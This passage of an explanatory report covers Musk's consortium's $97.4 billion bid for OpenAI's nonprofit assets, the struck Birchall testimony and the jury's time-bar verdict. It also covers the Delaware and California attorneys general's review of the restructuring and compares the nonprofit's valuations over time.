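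OpenAI's lawyers objected, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers struck the answer because Birchall had not explained how he knew this. Musk's lawyer then questioned him in smaller steps, and he repeated the line about both sides of the table. Bradley Wilson, cross-examining for OpenAI, asked how much of his knowledge came from anyone other than lawyers. Birchall said he would find that hard to untangle. The Verge (2026) reported in its live coverage that he also said he had no firsthand knowledge of the bid. Wilson moved to strike all of Birchall's testimony about the bid, and the judge sent the jury home early.

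Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*, reports instead that Musk's lawyers let the topic in by accident when they failed to object to a document during Musk's cross-examination. Both accounts may be true, since Musk testified just before Birchall. But the question to Birchall was deliberate, and the judge stopped the trial to deal with Birchall's testimony.

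With the jury gone, the judge questioned Birchall herself. He said he had called potential investors who had long-standing relationships with Musk to ask if they wanted to join. He gave them the total price and no other numbers, then passed them on to lawyers. As far as he knew, nobody in the group had documents from inside OpenAI. He did not remember discussing the bid with Musk, and he did not know that Toberoff also represented some of the other bidders.

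He also could not remember who had chosen the price. He said it had come to him from the legal team, not from Musk, and he could not recall anyone but Toberoff working on the analysis behind it. If that is right, OpenAI's theory that the sum was Musk's private joke is harder to believe, though it doesn't show that anyone had valued the assets carefully. Gonzalez Rogers struggled to see how he could have helped raise such a sum and recall so little. She told him he "must have been very convincing" when he called investors, but was "not very convincing today."

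She also asked whether a lawyer had told him that the bid was part of the litigation. Birchall said no, it was strictly a business deal. His answer was awkward for Musk's team because Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, had objected to deposition questions about the bid by saying the communications were privileged, and OpenAI's discovery on the subject had been blocked before trial. Privilege can cover legal advice about a purchase but not the purchase itself, and courts do not usually let a party withhold information on a subject before trial and then use it in front of the jury.

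Gonzalez Rogers then asked who had written the note. After some silence, and a suggestion that a junior lawyer had written it, Toberoff stood up and took responsibility, saying he had thought the question "appropriate". *Don't 'Throw' Young Attys Under Bus, Judge Warns Musk Atty* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the next day the judge told him not to "throw young lawyers under the bus" and called the testimony a "waste of time".

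The judge also said that day that she would strike Birchall's testimony about the bid. According to Swift (2026), in *Musk fixer's testimony about $97bn bid for OpenAI will be struck*, her reason was that Birchall had no personal knowledge of the bid. Witnesses may generally testify only to what they have seen, heard or done themselves. Birchall had made the calls to investors, but he seems to have learned the purpose of the bid and the source of its price from lawyers. Jurors must disregard struck testimony, but striking it doesn't mean that the judge found it false.

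Birchall's account still has some value outside the courtroom. He spoke under oath, he had recruited the investors, and his account matches the letter Toberoff wrote a month before the bid, asking for an auction. His testimony also resembles OpenAI's complaint. OpenAI alleged that Musk had tried to raise the floor for the nonprofit's valuation, and Birchall said that the bidders wanted the attorney general to have a market price to consider. The two sides disagreed about whether the nonprofit was being underpaid and whether the consortium would really have bought the assets, and Birchall's testimony doesn't settle either point. A bidder can want to set a price and also be willing to pay it, but Birchall did not say how the group would have financed the purchase.

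Bret Taylor, the board's chair, told the jury about the refusal on 12 May. He objected to one person controlling the mission, a reason that Savitt's letter had left out. Taylor gave this reason fifteen months after the letter, while chairing an organisation that Musk was suing. But Sutskever's 2017 email shows that the objection was older than the bid.

### The verdict and the counterclaims

The trial ended without a decision on either side's arguments about the bid. On 18 May, after deliberating for two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their finding was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the time limit for suing was three years and that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk filed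 his federal suit in August 2024, so the events that made it late took place years before the bid.

The American Bazaar reported that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers had already suggested that an appeal would be difficult. The date Musk learned enough to sue is largely a question of fact, and appeals courts usually defer to the trial court on such questions.

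The jury had considered only Musk's claims, so its verdict left OpenAI's counterclaims undecided. It is unclear whether OpenAI has pursued them since, or how far Musk's appeal has progressed. If OpenAI did pursue the counterclaims, it could demand the consortium's messages and Toberoff's work on the price. But to prove its losses from the bid, it might have to disclose the financial analysis that its directors commissioned in February 2025, including anything their advisers said about the value of the nonprofit's assets.

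## The attorneys general and the price of the nonprofit's interest

The board could reject Musk's bid without anyone's approval, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California were reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan and could challenge it. Birchall testified that the bidders wanted California's attorney general to take their price into account.

### Why two states had a say

A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors for selling its property too cheaply, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous and scattered to go to court, so American states leave most of this enforcement to their attorneys general. Delaware had a say because OpenAI incorporated there. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all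 of humanity". California had a say because OpenAI works there. In the agreement that closed his review, the California Attorney General (2025) said that his duty to protect charitable assets extends to out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California.

Both attorneys general were asking about the nonprofit's assets months before the bid. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024. According to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General*, she asked to see the terms of any deal before OpenAI completed it, so that charitable assets would not pass to private interests "without due consideration". Bret Taylor responded that the nonprofit would get "full value for its current stake". According to Obsolete's summary of her December court brief, Jennings said she had to review whether the deal was fair, whether the assets would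 lose their charitable purpose, whether the for-profit would keep to that purpose and whether the directors were doing their duty.

California's questions were more directly about money. On 6 December 2024 the office of its attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked OpenAI to explain by 8 January how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit and what they were worth. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) also describes the precedent critics had in mind. Blue Cross of California, a health insurer, moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and eventually gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that whoever took control of OpenAI should likewise pay a separate nonprofit for that control. In October 2024 he put the price at no less than $30 billion.

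OpenAI later objected that California's actions against health charities relied on a statute about health facilities. That limits Blue Cross as a precedent, but Bonta's general duty to protect charitable assets didn't depend on that statute.

### Toberoff asks for an auction

Toberoff wrote to both attorneys general on 7 January 2025, five weeks before the bid and the day before OpenAI's answers to California were due. O'Brien reported that Toberoff told them he assumed they would provide "a process for competitive bidding" to determine the fair market value of OpenAI's charitable assets, and asked about its terms and timing. The Financial Times' *Musk calls on California and Delaware to force auction of OpenAI stake* adds that he was writing on behalf of big AI investors who wanted to take part.

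Toberoff argued that only an auction could ensure the nonprofit got the most for its assets, according to a longer version of the article in the NZ Herald. OpenAI proposed to rely on independent financial advisers instead, but an adviser's estimate is weaker evidence of value than money from a real buyer, especially when the seller hires the adviser.

An OpenAI spokesperson responded, "Elon is engaging in lawfare," meaning that he was using the law as a weapon. The statement, quoted in Reuters' *Musk asks state AGs to auction off OpenAI stake in nonprofit restructuring*, did not address the merits of an auction. A person familiar with OpenAI's thinking told the Financial Times that the company had no plans for one and that Musk's camp simply wanted "more chaos". In its April counterclaims, OpenAI argued that the attorneys general had no basis for forcing a sale "for the benefit of Musk and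 his associates".

No auction followed. In February the consortium made its offer anyway, which gave both offices an outside figure to compare with OpenAI's.

### What the figures measured

An outside offer matters to a regulator because fair market value is the price a willing and informed buyer and seller would agree on. Chan Loui pointed out that OpenAI's directors would therefore have to justify a smaller payment. They might show that the consortium could not pay, that it wanted to buy something else, or that selling to it would defeat the charity's purpose. Nolan (2025) wrote in *Elon Musk’s $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI could cause problems* that California could block the restructuring if it judged OpenAI's payment too low in light of Musk's bid.

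The payment OpenAI had in mind was lower than the $97.4 billion bid. In October 2024 The Information reported that the nonprofit would get at least 25% of the new company. Obsolete valued a 25% stake at $37.5 billion, which implies a company worth $150 billion. Investors had just valued OpenAI at $157 billion, including the $6.6 billion they had invested, which would make the stake worth about $39 billion. In late January 2025 the Financial Times reported a figure of around $30 billion, about 19% of the October valuation, and said that the final price was still open.

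By the time of the bid, the October valuation was out of date. Nolan reported that OpenAI was in talks to raise money at a valuation of up to $300 billion, in the round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank that OpenAI announced on 31 March. At $300 billion, a 25% stake would be worth $75 billion. More than half of the gap between $37.5 billion and Musk's $97.4 billion therefore came from the rise in OpenAI's value, which its advisers would have had to take into account even if Musk had not bid.

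The rest could be a control premium, the extra amount buyers pay for the power to run a company. Obsolete put the usual premium at 20–30%. Adding 30% to $75 billion gives $97.5 billion, almost exactly the bid. This may be a coincidence, since Toberoff did not explain the calculation in his letter and Birchall could not remember who chose the price.

The same premium can make the bid look generous or low, depending on how it is applied. The nonprofit controlled all of OpenAI, not just a quarter of it, so Obsolete applied the premium to the whole $300 billion. It also allowed for premiums as high as 70%, and estimated that control alone could be worth between $60 billion and $210 billion. Adding the low end of that range to a $75 billion stake gives $135 billion, which is more than the $97.4 billion bid.

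In the restructuring completed in October 2025, the nonprofit received about 26% of the for-profit, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant entitling it to more shares if OpenAI's value rose tenfold over 15 years. The latest figure comes from a tax filing that The New York Times reported in December 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the report, which values the nonprofit's interest as of 31 December 2025 at $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, presumably the warrant.

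| Date and occasion | Value | What the nonprofit would receive or held | Control of the for-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, reported plan | $37.5 billion | Shares, at least 25% | Given up |
| January 2025, reported plan | About $30 billion | Shares | Given up |
| February 2025, Musk's bid | $97.4 billion | Cash, subject to due diligence | Sold to the consortium |
| October 2025, restructuring | About $130 billion | Shares, about 26%; warrant not counted | Kept |
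| December 2025, tax filing | About $167 billion | Shares and rights to shares | Kept |

The nonprofit kept control and ended up with more on paper, $167 billion compared with the $97.4 billion bid. That does not by itself show that the board was right to refuse, because the directors could not have known in February how fast OpenAI's valuation would rise, and the nonprofit could have invested Musk's cash in the meantime.

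A charity can also spend cash more easily than shares in a private company. Investors set such a company's valuation by buying a small part of it, and the nonprofit might not get the same price if it tried to sell a quarter of OpenAI. The nonprofit started 2025 with only about $14 million on hand. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that it granted about $41 million that year, a tiny fraction of its paper wealth, although it received the shares only in late October. With $97 billion in cash, it could have given away far more and done so much sooner, but the consortium had not committed to paying that sum.

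### Whether the bid set a floor

Obsolete wrote on the day of the bid that Musk seemed to be trying to put a floor under the price, and OpenAI later accused him of the same thing. The bid did not legally prevent the nonprofit from accepting less. A regulator can treat an offer as evidence of value, but its weight depends on whether the bidder would have paid, because a bidder who expects a refusal can name a high price without expecting to pay it.

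A weaker claim is that the bid helped the nonprofit get more. Its stake did end up worth more than $97.4 billion, but mostly because OpenAI's valuation had more than tripled in a year. The nonprofit's share barely rose, from the 25% reported in October 2024 to about 26%, though it rose from about 19% if the January report of $30 billion was right. The nonprofit also kept control, which the December plan would have taken away, so it did get a better deal than OpenAI first proposed.

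The bid may have contributed to that, since an offer of $97.4 billion made it harder to defend giving up control for $30 billion in shares. But OpenAI was also under pressure from the attorneys general, Musk's lawsuit, and charities and former employees who opposed the plan, and no public document credits the bid.

OpenAI at one stage planned to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake, slightly more than the bid. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen still asked both officials to reject the plan, complaining that OpenAI as a whole already functioned as a for-profit company.

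### How California treated the bidder

Musk had meanwhile asked California for permission to sue OpenAI and Altman on the state's behalf, as a relator. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director and his fellow plaintiff, joined the request. Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, refused it on 14 April 2025. MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) quotes her as writing that "Musk seeks the charitable assets for his own use", while a relator should generally have no personal stake.

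The bid was the obvious basis for that remark, and Musk's lawyers took it that way. *Musk Rips Calif. AG Decision To Not Join Suit Against OpenAI* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that they complained the next day that the decision "mischaracterizes or misunderstands" the consortium. They also repeated their February position that Musk would not buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was, as Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Noble would not reconsider. *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (MLex, 2025) reports her reply that the law gave her no basis to do so and that she was answering "as a courtesy".

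The bid had therefore probably hurt Musk with one of the two offices it was supposed to influence. Noble also based her decision on her finding that he had not shown how his action would serve the public. OpenAI submitted the decision to the federal court the next day with its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

### Keeping control, and what that did to the bid

Other critics used the bid more as Musk might have hoped, to support a challenge to the restructuring. On 9 April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent Bonta the *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), which cited the bid. They asked him to halt the restructuring, secure the full value of the charity's assets and move those assets to one or more independent nonprofits. OpenAI complained that the petition's request for a valuation rested on a "sham bid by a financially motivated competitor".

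OpenAI changed its plan before it replied. On 5 May it announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the for-profit, which would still become a public benefit corporation. OpenAI said the board had decided this after talking to civic leaders and both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice gave the attorneys general a larger role, crediting "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Neither OpenAI nor the department said the bid influenced the decision.

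OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta on 15 May, relied on the new plan to rebut the petitioners. OpenAI's lawyers, including Savitt, wrote that it was "just not true" that the company proposed to end the nonprofit's control. That was correct in May, but the petitioners had written in April, when OpenAI still planned to end that control. The lawyers added in a footnote that Musk's bid "would have no relevance" even if it had been genuine, because control would not change hands.

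This was OpenAI's best argument against using the bid as a benchmark, though it was overstated. Musk had offered one price for everything the nonprofit owned, including control, and a charity that keeps control does not need to be paid for it. But the same letter said the nonprofit would exchange its "current economic interests" for shares. Those interests included its right to profits above the investors' caps, which the consortium had also offered to buy, so someone still had to judge whether the shares were a fair exchange. The bid was little help because the consortium had not said how much of its price was for control and how much for future profits.

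Jennings hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal. The bank's independent review meant she did not have to choose between the valuation from OpenAI's advisers and the one from its competitor.

### The October 2025 agreements

OpenAI formally notified California of the final transaction on 10 and 13 October 2025. Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit dated 27 October, and Jennings announced her Statement of No Objection the next day. Both officials agreed, on conditions, not to object to the restructuring, but neither formally approved it. Fortune (2025) reported that the for-profit would become OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control.

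The two sets of conditions overlap heavily, and most of them concern control and safety:

- The nonprofit's board alone appoints the for-profit's directors and can remove them.
- The for-profit has the same mission as the nonprofit. On safety and security, its directors may consider only that mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks or halt its release. Its chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the for-profit's board.
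- The nonprofit gets access to the for-profit's research, technology and staff. California's agreement makes this free of charge.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not also be directors of the for-profit.

California's agreement also covers any future sale. The for-profit needs the nonprofit's written consent to sell material assets, and the nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control. He may hire experts to review the deal at the nonprofit's expense. The nonprofit's board can still give up its controlling shares, so these terms do not rule out another offer like Musk's, but they make it much harder for the board to accept one before the state has had time to look at the price.

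Neither California's agreement nor Jennings's announcement mentions the bid, Musk or xAI, and neither gives a value for the nonprofit's stake. Jennings's office said only that it had worked to ensure that the nonprofit was "treated fairly", including financially. California's agreement relies on OpenAI's representations, including one that the restructuring was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Moelis probably knew of the bid and could have considered it in its analysis, but nothing in the two documents suggests that the bid affected the outcome.

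San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reported that experts and advocates worried the for-profit could end up in charge despite the safeguards and the nonprofit's formal control. The conditions make this possible because they let most of the people who oversee the for-profit on the nonprofit's behalf also sit on the for-profit's board. California requires those directors to take annual training on their separate duties, but the for-profit's compliance chief helps provide it.

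The day after Jennings's announcement, Toberoff said in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) that the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal". The review had lasted more than a year, although California signed only about two weeks after it received formal notice. His objection is stronger if he meant that the deal did not end Musk's lawsuit, because California's agreement, by its terms, does not determine anyone's rights in other litigation.

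### OpenAI's own request to the attorneys general

On 6 April 2026, three weeks before the trial, OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accused him of potential "improper and anti-competitive behavior" in his efforts to block the restructuring. Kwon wrote that Musk had repeatedly tried and failed "to wrest control of the nonprofit for his personal gain".

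The accusation resembled Noble's remark of a year earlier, so California at least had already shown some sympathy for it. OpenAI no longer needed either office's help to complete the restructuring. But the judge had postponed OpenAI's counterclaims over the bid until after Musk's case, and the letter let the company make a similar complaint before the jury heard Musk's case. It is unclear whether either attorney general opened an investigation.
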